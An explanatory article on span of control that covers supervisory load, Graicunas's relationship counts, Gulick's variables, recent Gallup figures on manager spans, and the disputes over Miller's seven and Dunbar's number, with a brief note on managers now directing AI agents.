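# Span of control: what sets how many subordinates, or AI agents, one person can direct

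## What span of control is and what depends on it

Span of control is the number of direct reports a supervisor has, meaning subordinates who answer to that supervisor with nobody in between. A span is narrow if that number is small and wide if it is large. The chief executive of a company with 10,000 employees may have a span of eight, because everyone else answers to one of those eight people or to somebody further down. According to the reference entry *Span of Control*, which also uses the name "management ratio", small businesses often get into trouble when the founder's span grows too wide.

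Management writers, armies and emergency services have long looked for the right number of subordinates for one person to direct. Since about 2025, people have asked the same question about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a given goal over many steps, using tools and acting on files or services. Fortune (2026) reported that companies increasingly expect their remaining managers to direct several agents, evaluate their work and combine the results.

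### Spans, supervisors and layers

A layer is one level of a hierarchy. For a fixed workforce, narrower spans mean more supervisors and more layers. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) gives the example of an organization with 600 production workers. With a span of four, it needs 202 supervisors in five layers. With a span of five, it needs 150 in four layers. The number of supervisors in the lowest layer is the number of workers divided by the span, and each higher layer is the layer below it divided by the span, until one person is left at the top. Fractions round up because a leftover subordinate still needs a supervisor.

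| Layer of supervisors | Span of four | Span of five |
|---|---|---|
| Directly above the workers | 600 ÷ 4 = 150 | 600 ÷ 5 = 120 |
| Next up | 150 ÷ 4 = 37.5, so 38 | 120 ÷ 5 = 24 |
| Next up | 38 ÷ 4 = 9.5, so 10 | 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8, so 5 |
| Next up | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so 3 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |
| Next up | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, so 1 | |
| All supervisors | 202 | 150 |

One extra subordinate per supervisor removes 52 supervisors, about a quarter of them. For N workers and a span of s, the number of supervisors is close to N ÷ (s − 1), which here gives 200 and 150. The savings therefore shrink as spans widen. Going from ten to eleven subordinates each in the same organization reduces the number of supervisors only from 67 to 61.

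Having fewer layers of management saves on salaries, and advocates add that each layer slows and distorts what passes through it. Meier and Bohte note that narrow spans imply close supervision, while wide ones require subordinates to act more on their own.

### The supervisor's time as a budget

If widening the span saves so much, something must stop firms from widening it indefinitely. The most obvious candidate is the supervisor's time. The supervisory load is the time and attention that one subordinate takes up in a given period. A span is feasible as long as the supervisor has enough time for the total load of all subordinates.

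The time goes on roughly five activities:

- assigning work, which includes explaining it;
- answering questions and settling the cases that a subordinate cannot settle alone;
- checking what comes back;
- coordinating, where one subordinate's task affects another's;
- coaching, from training a newcomer to talking over how someone's work is going.

Anything that changes the feasible span must do so through one of these or by changing the time available. Luther Gulick, a scholar of public administration, named three such factors in a 1937 essay that Meier and Bohte took as their starting point. He thought that a supervisor can handle fewer subordinates when their jobs are diverse, since each kind of job brings its own questions. A stable organization allows more, because experienced workers need little training or oversight. Spreading staff over several buildings allows fewer, because the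 supervisor loses face-to-face contact. Gulick complained that writers who set the limit at three, five, eight or twelve had paid too little attention to these differences. His complaint is fair, because a limit set for one job can't be applied to another without knowing how much work each subordinate creates for the supervisor.

The load has two parts. One grows with each subordinate. The other comes from interaction among the subordinates, and it matters where their work interlocks, meaning that one person's task affects another's and somebody has to coordinate them. Write n for the span, a for the weekly hours that each subordinate takes up individually, m for the number of pairs whose work interlocks, b for the weekly hours that each such pair takes up, and T for the hours available. The span is feasible while

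n × a + m × b ≤ T.

Harter's *Span of Control*, an article published by the polling company Gallup in January 2026, provides a usable figure for T. It reports that American managers spend a median of 40% of their time on their own work, such as serving customers or contributing to the projects they lead. That leaves 24 hours in a 40-hour week. The other values here are invented for illustration. If each subordinate takes two hours and no work interlocks, twelve subordinates use up the 24 hours. Now suppose everybody's work affects everybody else's, and each pair takes another quarter of an hour of the supervisor's time. Eight people form 28 pairs, so the load is 16 + 7 = 23 hours, which fits. Nine people form 36 pairs, so the load is 18 + 9 = 27 hours, which does not. The feasible span has dropped from twelve to eight, although no subordinate has become less able or more demanding.

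Supervisors easily overlook the second part because the organization chart shows only the lines between a supervisor and each subordinate. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, based his case for narrow spans on that part in *Relationship in Organization*, first published in 1933. He also argued that the brain can attend to only a limited number of separate items at once. The sum above misses this limit because it counts only hours, so it treats twenty hours of work in long blocks the same as twenty hours in five-minute interruptions.

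Among managers in Harter's data who spend more than 40% of their time on their own work, nearly half lead fewer than five people and about three quarters lead fewer than ten. This is consistent with a time budget, in which less time for supervision means a smaller feasible span. But causation could run the other way, since a firm may well give a manager extra work because the team is small.

### Who counts as a subordinate

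All of this assumes that one can count subordinates, which is hard in practice because organization charts, the usual source, are misleading. *Readings in Global Organization Design* describes ward sisters who are unsure how far they control the night nurses, social-work team leaders who are unclear how responsible they are for their members' work, and local bank managers who regularly bypass their regional officers and go to headquarters. Such a regional officer has a much narrower span than the chart shows. Deputies and assistants also make the count uncertain, because colleagues often dispute how much authority they hold.

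Ouchi and Dowling (1974), in *Defining the Span of Control*, argued that the span is worth measuring because it indicates how close the contact is between a superior and subordinates. They showed that different working definitions produce very different average spans from the same data on department managers in retail stores. The definitions differed in whether they allowed for the time a manager spent on the selling floor, help from the store's buyers, and part-time staff.

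An invented department shows how much such choices can change the span. It has twelve half-time salespeople and one manager, who is on the floor for half the week. A buyer spends a quarter of the week helping to supervise. Dividing the number of salespeople by the number of managers gives a span of 12. Counting only the manager's time on the floor gives 12 ÷ 0.5 = 24. Adding the buyer's time gives 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16. Also converting the salespeople to full-time equivalents gives 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8. All four calculations are valid, although the largest result is three times the smallest.

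The definition of span also affects research results. Ouchi and Dowling found that the correlation between span and other features of an organization changed with the measure, so two studies can disagree about which features accompany a wide span simply because they measured span differently. Zoller and Muldoon's *Journey of a concept* (2020) gives this sort of imprecision as one reason scholars largely dropped the subject after the 1970s. It says that so many factors affect span that it was hard to study effectively.

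Large studies often use staff ratios instead of measuring spans directly, because payroll records supply the ratios. Meier and Bohte did so for 678 Texas school districts from 1994 to 1997 and found an average of 13.8 teachers per school administrator, with districts ranging from 3.0 to 30.5. One level up, the average was 2.4 school administrators per central-office administrator. Organizations are seldom regular pyramids, as the gap between these averages suggests, so a single span figure for a whole organization can mislead. But the upper-level ratio fell to 0.2 in at least one district, or five central-office administrators for every school administrator, which cannot be a span of control. The ratio evidently also counts central-office administrators who do not supervise schools.

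The ratio of all workers to all supervisors also understates the span by about one, because it doesn't count the supervisors who report to other supervisors. In the 600-worker example, there are 150 supervisors, so the ratio is four, but the span is five.

### How wide spans are now

The most quoted figures for the United States come from Gallup. According to Harter, managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% more than in 2013, when Gallup first measured it. The median has stayed at about five or six. About 37% of managers have fewer than five direct reports and 66% have fewer than ten, while 13% have 25 or more. Growth in that last group accounts for much of the rise in the average from 2024 to 2025.

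Both figures are right, but they measure different things. The typical manager leads about six people, but many employees belong to very large teams. At an average of 12.1 direct reports each, a hundred managers have about 1,210 in total, and the 13 with the largest teams must have at least 325 of those, more than a quarter.

The press has mostly reported the average. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in April that the average American manager now oversees 12 people, nearly double the number in 2013. Gallup's own figure, an increase of "nearly 50%", is safer, since it implies a starting point of about eight people, whereas a doubling would require about six. Lichtenberg's most extreme case is a new applied AI engineering division at Meta with 50 employees to each manager. Harter considers 15 to 30 minutes of conversation with each person a week enough for meaningful feedback.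 That comes to between three and six hours a week for 12 people and between 12.5 and 25 hours for 50. The upper end exceeds the 24 hours that the median manager has left for all supervision. A unit like Meta's can therefore work only if its managers have far less work of their own, or if someone or something else takes over much of the load.

Spans differ between samples. AEEN's press release *The trend towards delayering to gain agility has left middle management* reports that the payroll company Gusto examined 8,500 small and medium-sized businesses and found that spans had doubled from three direct reports in 2019. This evidence is weaker than Gallup's and concerns smaller firms, but Gusto also found an increase.

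Firms are widening spans mainly by removing layers. In the consultancy Korn Ferry's 2025 Workforce Survey, reported by Fortune, 41% of employees said their organization had trimmed management layers. Employers say they want lower costs and faster decisions. In September, Khosrowshahi (2026) told Uber's staff in *Building a simpler, faster Uber* that growth had brought more layers, more coordination and more fragmented ownership, and announced a cut of about 10% of the workforce. Uber plans to nearly halve the number of teams with only one or two direct reports and to cut the number of employees seven or more layers below the chief executive by 20%, according to The Straits Times' *Uber to lay off 10% of its workers in biggest cuts* (2026). Uber had about 34,000 employees at the end of 2025. If every manager had eight direct reports, all of these employees would fit within five layers of the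 top, so the existence of a seventh layer suggests that some managers have very few reports.

AI is the newer reason. As Lichtenberg describes the argument, if software can handle scheduling, summarize performance reviews and monitor project timelines, a firm needs fewer people to coordinate the rest. The load per subordinate then falls, and the feasible span widens. One analyst told Fortune that much of management had turned into "workflow babysitting", which AI agents do well. The economist David Deming, in Hindustan Times' *Why the Purge of Middle Managers Could Backfire*, also identifies coordination as a central part of managers' work.

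It is unclear how much of the widening AI explains. Khosrowshahi did not blame Uber's cuts on AI, and the trend is much older. *How many direct reports is too many?* (Leth, 2026) cites research by Neilson and Wulf showing that chief executives' spans rose from about five in the mid-1980s to nearly ten two decades later. Leth attributes this change to delayering and budgets. Removing a layer widens spans immediately, whether or not the load per subordinate has fallen. Fortune's reporting suggests that in many firms the load has not fallen yet, since most are at an early stage of adopting AI and many lack the systems to automate coordination at scale.

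## Counting relationships: Graicunas and the rule of narrow spans

The best-known argument for narrow spans is based on counting the relationships in a team as well as the people. Graicunas made it in the 1930s to explain a rule he believed armies had followed for centuries. He took the rule from the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, who had put it into numbers in *The Soul and Body of an Army*.

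### Hamilton's three to six

Hamilton thought that the average person can direct between three and six others. He based this on how often subordinates need their superior. Someone who delegates to two experienced branch heads will not have enough to do, because they will seldom refer anything to their superior. Three heads keep the superior fairly busy, and six give most bosses a ten-hour day. As a warning, Hamilton described a politician who took over munitions and gave seventeen subchiefs direct access to him. The politician held up everyone's work and, he claimed, nearly died of overwork.

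This argument about supervisory load implies that six people who fill a ten-hour day each take an hour and forty minutes, or more than eight hours over a five-day week. Harter estimates that useful feedback takes 15 to 30 minutes of conversation a week, a small fraction of that. Hamilton had heads of whole branches in mind, so his numbers can't be right for every kind of subordinate.

He allowed for this with what he called a by-law: the smaller the responsibility of each member, the larger the group may be. Groups should be close to three near the top of an organization and close to six near the bottom. A later mathematical model, *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, supports the by-law for different reasons. In the model, the best structure minimizes the sum of wages and losses from slow decisions, and its spans widen at each level down. If wages are ignored, the optimum spans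 are equal at every level. The model therefore fits Hamilton's by-law better for businesses than for the armies he knew, where cost matters less.

Some businessmen had come to similar numbers. Graicunas quotes H. P. Kendall, who in 1922 recalled hearing the president of General Electric say that eight or nine people reported to him. The president thought this was too many and was reorganizing to cut the number to four or five. But most businesses still treated the question as open, and Graicunas believed that theory could settle it.

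### Tom, Dick and Harry

Graicunas's paper appeared in March 1933 in the bulletin of the International Management Institute in Geneva. Luther Gulick and the British consultant Lyndall Urwick reprinted it in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937). Nickols (2011), in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*, reports that Urwick had also helped formulate it.

Graicunas thought that supervisors underestimate their burden because they count only their dealings with each subordinate. In his example, Tom supervises Dick and Harry, and has three kinds of relationship to keep in mind:

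- Direct single relationships: Tom with Dick, and Tom with Harry. There are two.
- Direct group relationships: Tom with Dick while Harry is present, and Tom with Harry while Dick is present. Graicunas includes these because people behave differently in company. There are two.
- Cross relationships: what Dick thinks of Harry, and what Harry thinks of Dick. Tom must consider both when he arranges work for them to do together in his absence. There are two.

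That makes six relationships. Counting the pair as one group, and the relationship between Dick and Harry as one relationship, reduces the total to four. Graicunas gives six as the maximum and four as the minimum.

A manager with n subordinates has n direct single relationships. The minimum number of cross relationships is n(n − 1)/2, one for each pair of subordinates. Counting each pair from both sides gives the maximum, n(n − 1).

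The groups take one more step. From n people one can pick 2^n different sets, including the empty set and the n sets with only one person. Leaving those out gives 2^n − n − 1 groups of two or more, which is the minimum. The maximum counts every group once for each of its members. A given person belongs to 2^n/2 − 1 groups, because each colleague is either in or out, and the case where all of them are out is not a group. Multiplying by n gives n(2^n/2 − 1). Adding the three kinds together:

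- maximum total = n(2^n/2 + n − 1)
- minimum total = 2^n + n(n − 1)/2 − 1

| Subordinates | Cross (max.) | Group (max.) | Total (max.) | Cross (min.) | Group (min.) | Total (min.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 10 | 26 | 41 |
| 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 | 15 | 57 | 78 |
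| 7 | 42 | 441 | 490 | 21 | 120 | 148 |
| 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 | 28 | 247 | 283 |
| 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 | 66 | 4,083 | 4,161 |

Later accounts sometimes misreport these figures. Nickols gives 24,564 as the total for twelve subordinates, but that is the number of group relationships alone. He also presents the minimum as the count for subordinates whose work is independent. The minimum and maximum cover the same team's possible relationships and differ only in how often they count each one. If the work were independent, most of the cross and group relationships would not matter.

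### From four subordinates to five

Graicunas put the most emphasis on the step from four subordinates to five. With four, each subordinate is involved in 11 relationships: one direct single, three cross and seven group. A fifth subordinate brings 20 new relationships and adds nine to each of the four colleagues, raising their figure to 20 as well. The maximum counts a group once for every member, so the additions come to 20 + 4 × 9 = 56, and the total rises from 44 to 100.

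That is an increase of 127%, while Graicunas put the gain in the unit's working capacity at 20%. Five subordinates are 25% more than four, so his figure is right only if Tom counts as a worker. The minimum count rises by 95%, from 21 to 41. By either count, the work of supervision appears to grow several times faster than the work done.

But the same comparison would rule out smaller teams too. Going from three subordinates to four raises the maximum from 18 to 44, an increase of 144%, and Graicunas did not object to a fourth subordinate. The percentage increase falls steadily toward 100% as the team grows, because each extra person roughly doubles the number of possible groups, so there is no break in the series at the fifth person. Setting a limit from the series requires knowing how many relationships a supervisor can manage.

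### Where the limit comes from

Graicunas's argument assumes its conclusion. He supposed that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, and concluded that nobody should have more than five subordinates and "most probably, only four". As the table shows, 12 and 28 are the maximum counts for four subordinates. Had he supposed limits of 56 and 1,016 instead, the same reasoning would have given eight.

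He reports no observations of supervisors to justify 12 and 28. The nearest thing to evidence is a remark beside a diagram listing every possible combination of subordinates. He says the combinations are easy to remember for four people but become "a maze of confusion" from five on. The list grows from 15 entries to 31 when a fifth person is added, if each person alone counts as an entry. But a supervisor doesn't need to memorize the list, so its length is a poor guide to how hard the job is.

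The upper figure of five stays under the ceiling only on the minimum count, which gives 10 cross and 26 group relationships. The maximum count gives 20 and 75, far above the ceiling. Graicunas preferred the maximum because he could not give the different kinds of relationship comparable weights and thought the most inclusive count was the safest. The choice between four and five therefore depends on a counting convention. He also argued that attention covers only about six items. If every relationship is an item, that would limit Tom to two subordinates, since he reaches six relationships with just Dick and Harry.

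A more basic objection is that most of these relationships are only possible ones. The large totals come almost entirely from groups, which account for 1,016 of the 1,080 relationships at eight subordinates. Without groups, the maximum is n², and a fifth subordinate raises it by 56%, from 16 to 25. In practice, supervisors ignore most of the groups they could form. A manager with seven subordinates who talks to each one alone and then holds a team meeting has eight conversations, although 127 different combinations are possible. In Gallup's data, 13% of American managers have at least 25 direct reports. With 25, the maximum is about 419 million relationships, and a week has only 604,800 seconds, so these managers cannot be attending to most of them.

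Active relationships also take up different amounts of a superior's time. Rogers (1972), an American army officer, pointed out in *Span of Control: An Analysis of the Influencing Factors* that Graicunas left out how frequent or severe they are. Even according to a passage Rogers quotes to explain the theory, many relationships will never need explicit attention. Two feuding department heads may take up more of a superior's week than twenty pairs who get on. The total time needed is the number of pairs whose work interlocks multiplied by the hours each pair takes, and Graicunas's formulas give neither figure. Hopej and Martan (2006), in *The determination of span of control*, compared his method with a later one and found essential failures in both.

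A weaker claim still holds. If everyone's work interlocks, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people, so the load can too. That is a good reason to check how subordinates' tasks are connected before adding another person. But nobody can derive a limit of four, or any other number, from this claim without measuring how long the connections take to manage.

### Work that interlocks

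Graicunas restricted his limit to "cases other than routine work". He wrote that cross and group relationships have much less force where one subordinate's task has no contact with another's. He thought this was common at the lowest level of an organization, where each worker has an assigned task and little to do with colleagues. He also used this separation of tasks to explain Hamilton's by-law that groups can be larger near the bottom.

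Subordinates at higher levels may also work separately. Graicunas's example is the general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War, who had six direct subordinates. Three of them led similar infantry brigades and had no regular cross relationships. If the work of all six were interlocked, the maximum would be 30 cross relationships, well over the supposed ceiling of 12. If only the work of the other three were interlocked, the maximum would be six. A head office with widely scattered branches is similar. He expected such cases to become rarer in business, because specialized departments depend on one another more than local branches do.

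This exception matters more than the formulas because it changes what a supervisor should count. A supervisor with fifteen subordinates who work separately may have fewer relationships to manage than one with five.

Urwick turned the argument into the rule that later writers repeated: nobody can directly supervise more than five, or at most six, subordinates "whose work interlocks". He had helped with the 1933 paper, so his rule is hardly independent support for it. His upper limit is also one higher than Graicunas's, even though a sixth subordinate raises the maximum count of relationships from 100 to 222, so he evidently did not derive his number from the formula either.

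Company presidents were not following the rule of narrow spans. Rogers cites a 1951 American Management Association survey of 141 companies, in which the median president had eight or nine direct reports. Of the 100 largest companies, 74 had presidents with more than six. Ernest Dale, who ran the survey, gave two reasons: presidents dealt directly with more people to improve communication, and many companies were cutting out middle managers.

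Figures like these show what presidents did, which may not have been wise. Graicunas had already offered a reason why spans become too wide. Subordinates want access to the highest possible superior because it brings status and chances of promotion, while superiors gain prestige by adding departments. Anyone who tries to simplify the arrangement seems to be questioning the superior's competence. These pressures are real enough and could explain why a company exceeds a sensible limit, but they are not evidence that the limit is six.

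In 1955 the management scholar Waino Suojanen attacked the rule in an article on whether the span of control was fact or fable. He argued that it no longer held in large, established companies, where senior executives work together so closely that the group does much of its own coordinating. Graicunas's case is weak here because Dick and Harry's relationship adds to Tom's load only if Tom has to manage it. If they settle matters between themselves, their work can still interlock without taking up his time.

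Urwick defended the rule in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1956. By then he had several critics, including the political scientist Herbert Simon, who had objected in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) to the extra layers that narrow spans create. Urwick accepted that wide spans save money and push responsibility downwards. According to Nickols's summary of the article, he insisted that companies weigh these benefits against the confusion and indecision that too wide a span brings, and thought the harm was often greater. He wrote that nothing damages morale faster than poor communication and superiors who seem not to know their own minds. To those who thought narrow spans undemocratic, he replied that subordinates have little say if their superior is too busy to talk to them.

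Urwick also treated efficient organizations with wide spans as exceptions, on the grounds that their subordinates' work did not interlock. This may be true of a chain of similar shops, but it is harder to believe of a manufacturer whose heads of sales, production and finance all report to the president, since a large order affects all three. His explanation also makes the rule very hard to test, because no wide span can count against it if success is taken as proof that the work did not interlock. A fair test would first establish how far the work interlocks, without looking at the span, and then compare results. Suojanen's objection would still remain, because the amount of interlocking work does not show who coordinates it.

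### Gulick's three variables

Gulick's essay in the 1937 volume is more cautious than Graicunas's chapter. Gulick believed the question had not been studied scientifically enough to settle. He thought authorities disagreed partly because the executives they observed had different capacities and working habits, and partly because the work was not comparable. He therefore looked for the conditions that change the span. The main ones are the three that Meier and Bohte took from him, which he called diversification of function (the diversity of jobs), time (the stability of the organization) and space (the spread of its staff over several buildings).

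Gulick illustrated diversity of function by contrasting an army general with a director of public works. The director can handle more immediate subordinates because they all work in engineering, while the general's come from many fields, each with its own technology. When everyone does the same job with the same materials, the supervisor can make much of the work routine. Meier and Bohte extend the idea of stability from experienced staff to everything else the organization takes in. If this year's cases resemble last year's, fewer of them need a supervisor's decision.

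These variables mainly affect the load each subordinate adds individually, whereas Graicunas was concerned with the load that arises from relationships between subordinates. The two loads can vary separately. Workers along an assembly line may do very similar jobs, so their supervisor has little to learn. But the supervisor has much to coordinate, because a delay by one worker holds up the rest. Someone who owns a shipping firm and a hotel chain has to learn about two very different businesses but has little to coordinate, since the heads of the two firms may never need to speak to each other.

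Gulick put no weights on his variables, so a manager with nine experienced subordinates in two buildings can't use them to tell whether a tenth would be too many. Readers also disagree about what he meant. Georgiou (2013), in *A Blast at the Past*, finds a longer list of conditions in the essay and reads Gulick as expecting wider spans where work is routine and easy to measure, at lower levels, and in large organizations. Meier and Bohte say that Gulick did not discuss size. They treat it as part of space and see arguments both ways: a larger organization is harder to supervise, but it can also employ more highly trained specialists who need little supervision.

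Their study of Texas school districts tested the three variables more than sixty years after Gulick proposed them. They measured one kind of diversity by the ethnic mix of each district's students, reasoning that educational needs differ between groups and that a mixed intake therefore gives schools more varied cases to handle. This measure is indirect because it captures differences between groups of students but misses differences in what teachers and administrators do. All three variables played a part in how districts set their spans, but their effects differed between administrators who supervised teachers and those who supervised other administrators.

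## Limits of attention and memory: Miller's seven and Dunbar's number

Graicunas took his six-item limit on attention from the recall of digits. Most people can repeat no more than six digits after hearing a string of them, and he wrote that the same "span of attention" governs other intellectual activities. He covered this in a few sentences and cited no experiment. Urwick also relied on the span of attention. According to Rogers, Urwick doubted that anyone could keep track of the group relations among more than five subordinates. Rogers agreed that psychologists had found such a limit, but he admitted that their findings did not strictly concern an executive's problems.

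Two later numbers made the argument look more scientific. The psychologist George Miller made the number seven famous in 1956, and the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar arrived at about 150 in the early 1990s.

### What Miller measured

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) compared two kinds of experiment. In the first, people identified stimuli that differed in only one respect. For example, listeners heard one of several tones and had to say which it was. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more.

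Miller expressed the limit in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives. Listeners' answers never carried more than about 2.5 bits, however many tones the experimenter added. Since 2^2.5 is about 5.7, listeners could reliably tell about six tones apart. The figure was about five for loudness, four for saltiness, and 10 to 15 for the position of a pointer on a line. The average was about 6.5.

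This limit applies to things that differ along a single dimension. When an experimenter varied tones in six ways at once, listeners could tell about 150 of them apart. People can recognize hundreds of faces because faces also differ in many ways. Subordinates do too, so a supervisor is unlikely to confuse them even when there are more than seven.

The second kind of experiment tested how many items people could repeat after hearing a list once. The limit was mainly on the number of items, almost regardless of how much information each contained. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each, but also about five words drawn from a list of a thousand, which carry about 10 bits each. Miller had first supposed that memory, like judgment, could hold a fixed amount of information. In that case, people who can repeat seven decimal digits, or about 23 bits, would manage only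 two or three words.

Miller called these items chunks. A chunk is a unit the person already knows, and its size depends on learning. A novice telegraph operator hears every dot and dash separately, while an experienced one hears letters, then words. Miller's colleague Sidney Smith practised converting binary digits into larger units. For example, replacing each group of three digits with one numeral turns 101000100111001110 into 504716. With enough practice, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits after hearing them once.

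Seven also seemed to appear in a third kind of experiment. When dots flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second, people could say how many there were without error up to five or six. Psychologists had once called this the span of attention, but Graicunas used that name for the recall of digits, which is a test of memory. Miller thought it was a fundamental mistake to attribute the three results to one underlying limit, and he ended by suspecting that the sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

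In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) put short-term memory capacity at three to five chunks and described Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. The average is about four when people cannot rehearse the items or use long-term memory to combine them into larger chunks. Cowan suggested that this limit may apply to the focus of attention, while other temporary stores lose their contents over time.

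### From lists to subordinates

Supervisors rarely have to keep all their subordinates in mind at once, as unfamiliar items and without notes, so a short-term memory limit of four or seven items should rarely cap their span. Their knowledge of each person is in long-term memory, which Cowan's estimate deliberately excludes, and they can keep deadlines and promises in a calendar. They also deal with people in turn, as doctors do with far more than seven patients, and Miller himself listed making judgments one after another as one way around the limit.

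Chunking helps too. The general with three similar infantry brigades could think of them as "the infantry" until one needed a decision. The numbers also don't match how many people managers direct. The median American manager has five or six direct reports, which is more than Cowan's four.

The limit matters more when one decision depends on several subordinates at once. Suppose two people out of nine fall ill and the supervisor has to share out their work. The supervisor has to consider the deadlines and skills of the other seven, and nobody can weigh so many facts in their head. Writing them down solves most of the problem, so the limit is a better reason to keep a written schedule than to have a smaller team.

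### How Dunbar arrived at 150

Dunbar's number comes from comparing primate species. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), Dunbar found that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, live in larger groups. He proposed that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can monitor.

Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, extended the result to people. His line for 36 genera of primates was

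log N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log C,

where N is the average group size and C is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The human neocortex takes up 1,006.5 of the brain's 1,251.8 cubic centimetres, so C is 1,006.5 ÷ 245.3, or about 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613, which makes log N about 2.17 and N about 148.

The 95% interval for Dunbar's predicted human group size runs from 100 to 231. The prediction extends a line beyond its data, because the human neocortex ratio is about 50% larger than the highest in any other primate. Dunbar acknowledged that statisticians discourage this but justified it as exploratory. Other measures of brain size gave him predictions from 108 to 249.

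Dunbar then looked for human groups of the predicted size. In nine traditional societies with good counts, groupings such as villages and clans averaged 148 people. Army companies usually have between 100 and 200 soldiers, and the Hutterites, a religious community that farms collectively, split their settlements at about 150. This is a lenient test because people form groups of many sizes and he asked only whether some kind of group matched. In the test's favour, the overnight camps and tribes in the same societies fell well outside the interval.

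In *The social brain hypothesis*, Dunbar (2024) places 150 within a series of circles of 1.5, 5, 15, 50, 150, 500, 1,500 and 5,000 people. Each circle includes the smaller ones and is about three times the size of the one before. *Serotonin–dopamine polarity and social polarization* calls the circle of 5 the support clique and the circle of 15 the sympathy group.

These two circles appeal to management writers because they are about the size of ordinary teams. Dunbar reports that businesses have widely applied his findings, and the consultancy Roland Berger's *Robin Dunbar on key numbers and group dynamics* presents them to managers.

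### The dispute over the estimate

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with more species. They also allowed for the similarity between closely related species, which aren't independent evidence. The model they thought best suited to Dunbar's hypothesis predicts an average human group of 69, with a 95% interval from 4 to 292. Other models gave averages from 16 to 109 and intervals reaching up to 520. They concluded that naming any single number is futile.

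They also objected that the line predicts an average, whereas people cite 150 as a maximum. Dunbar had explained in 1993 that he used averages because a primate group at its largest is often about to break up, so the average is a better guide to the size the animals can sustain. That may be right for baboons, but many stable groups are larger than average, so the figure cannot be a strict ceiling.

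Dunbar replied in *Dunbar's number* (The Conversation, 2021), accusing his critics of an elementary statistical error. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line, assumes that the brain size measurements contain no errors. If they do, the line comes out too flat and the prediction for large-brained humans too low. He said that least squares gives 71, while his own method, reduced major axis regression, gives 158 on the same data. He also wanted a separate line for apes and stressed that the number counts meaningful relationships, not casual acquaintances.

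The critics answered in The Conversation's *Why we dispute Dunbar's number* (2021) that they had reached the same conclusion with other methods, and that Dunbar's method makes the fitted line too steep. The second objection has some merit, because the size of his slope is the spread of one variable divided by the spread of the other, so it stays the same however weakly the two are related. When the critics applied his method to their own data, they got a predicted human group size of 290 using all primates and 404 using only monkeys and apes.

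| Calculation | Predicted group size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, 1993 | 148 | 100–231 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, preferred model | 69 | 4–292 |
| Dunbar's method on the critics' data, all primates | 290 | 226–372 |
| Dunbar's method on the critics' data, monkeys and apes | 404 | 301–543 |

In a 2024 article, Dunbar says that all but five of more than fifty published analyses find that brain size predicts group size. That supports a relationship between the two but does not make the prediction for humans precise. He now has better, direct evidence from 23 studies of personal networks and communities, which put the human average near 150, though he adds that individuals vary considerably. Even if the primate calculation failed completely, 150 could still be a fair description of how many people someone typically knows well.

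### Personal ties and reporting lines

Dunbar's number isn't a span of control, even if he is right about the average. In his own example, an army company consists of three or four rifle platoons of 30 to 40 soldiers, a headquarters unit and sometimes a heavy weapons unit. If each unit has its own leader, the company commander's span is between four and six.

The Hutterites split a settlement when it grows too large for peer pressure to keep order, because they would rather divide than set up a police force. Dunbar also mentions an informal business rule that a company of more than 150 people needs formal lines of responsibility. In both cases the number is the size a group can reach before it needs supervisors, not the number of people each supervisor can direct.

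Dunbar's smaller circles don't work as limits on direct reports either, because they include family and friends. A supervisor with a partner and three children would have room for only one direct report in the circle of five. Lindenfors and colleagues jokingly made a similar point about the Swedish tax authority, which reorganized its offices to stay within 150 people even though its staff also knew people outside work. Supervising someone also takes different work from maintaining a relationship. A supervisor may have to assign and check a newcomer's work every day while barely knowing them, but does neither for an old friend.

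Burgess and Dunbar (2024), in *Causal evidence for social group sizes from Wikipedia editing data*, studied groups working together instead of personal networks. The groups that form to edit an article cluster around four people for a regular team and around eight when disagreement is greatest. But the editors collaborate voluntarily, so these figures don't measure how many people one editor could direct.

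Dunbar's account is more useful on how much time relationships take. Monkeys and apes maintain theirs by grooming, which occupies both animals and can be done with only one partner at a time. Dunbar calculated in 1993 that members of a group of 148 would have to spend 42% of the day grooming, while no primate seems able to spend more than about 20%. He suggested that language evolved partly to save this time, since a speaker can reach several listeners at once.

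Supervisors save time when a team meeting replaces a round of separate conversations. But Dunbar found that informal conversations tend to split once more than about four people join in, so a larger meeting needs someone to chair it. The number of people a supervisor can keep in touch with therefore depends partly on how they communicate, which an estimate based on brain size leaves out. Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon, in *Dunbar's Number* (2011), criticized Dunbar for ignoring the practices and social structures that people develop to make up for such limits.

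### Attention as a cost

Miller found that people who judge several aspects of something at once get more information in total but judge each aspect less accurately. Similarly, a supervisor with more people to watch can probably follow all of them roughly or a few of them closely. Accuracy falls gradually, so this tradeoff does not set a specific limit on the number of subordinates.

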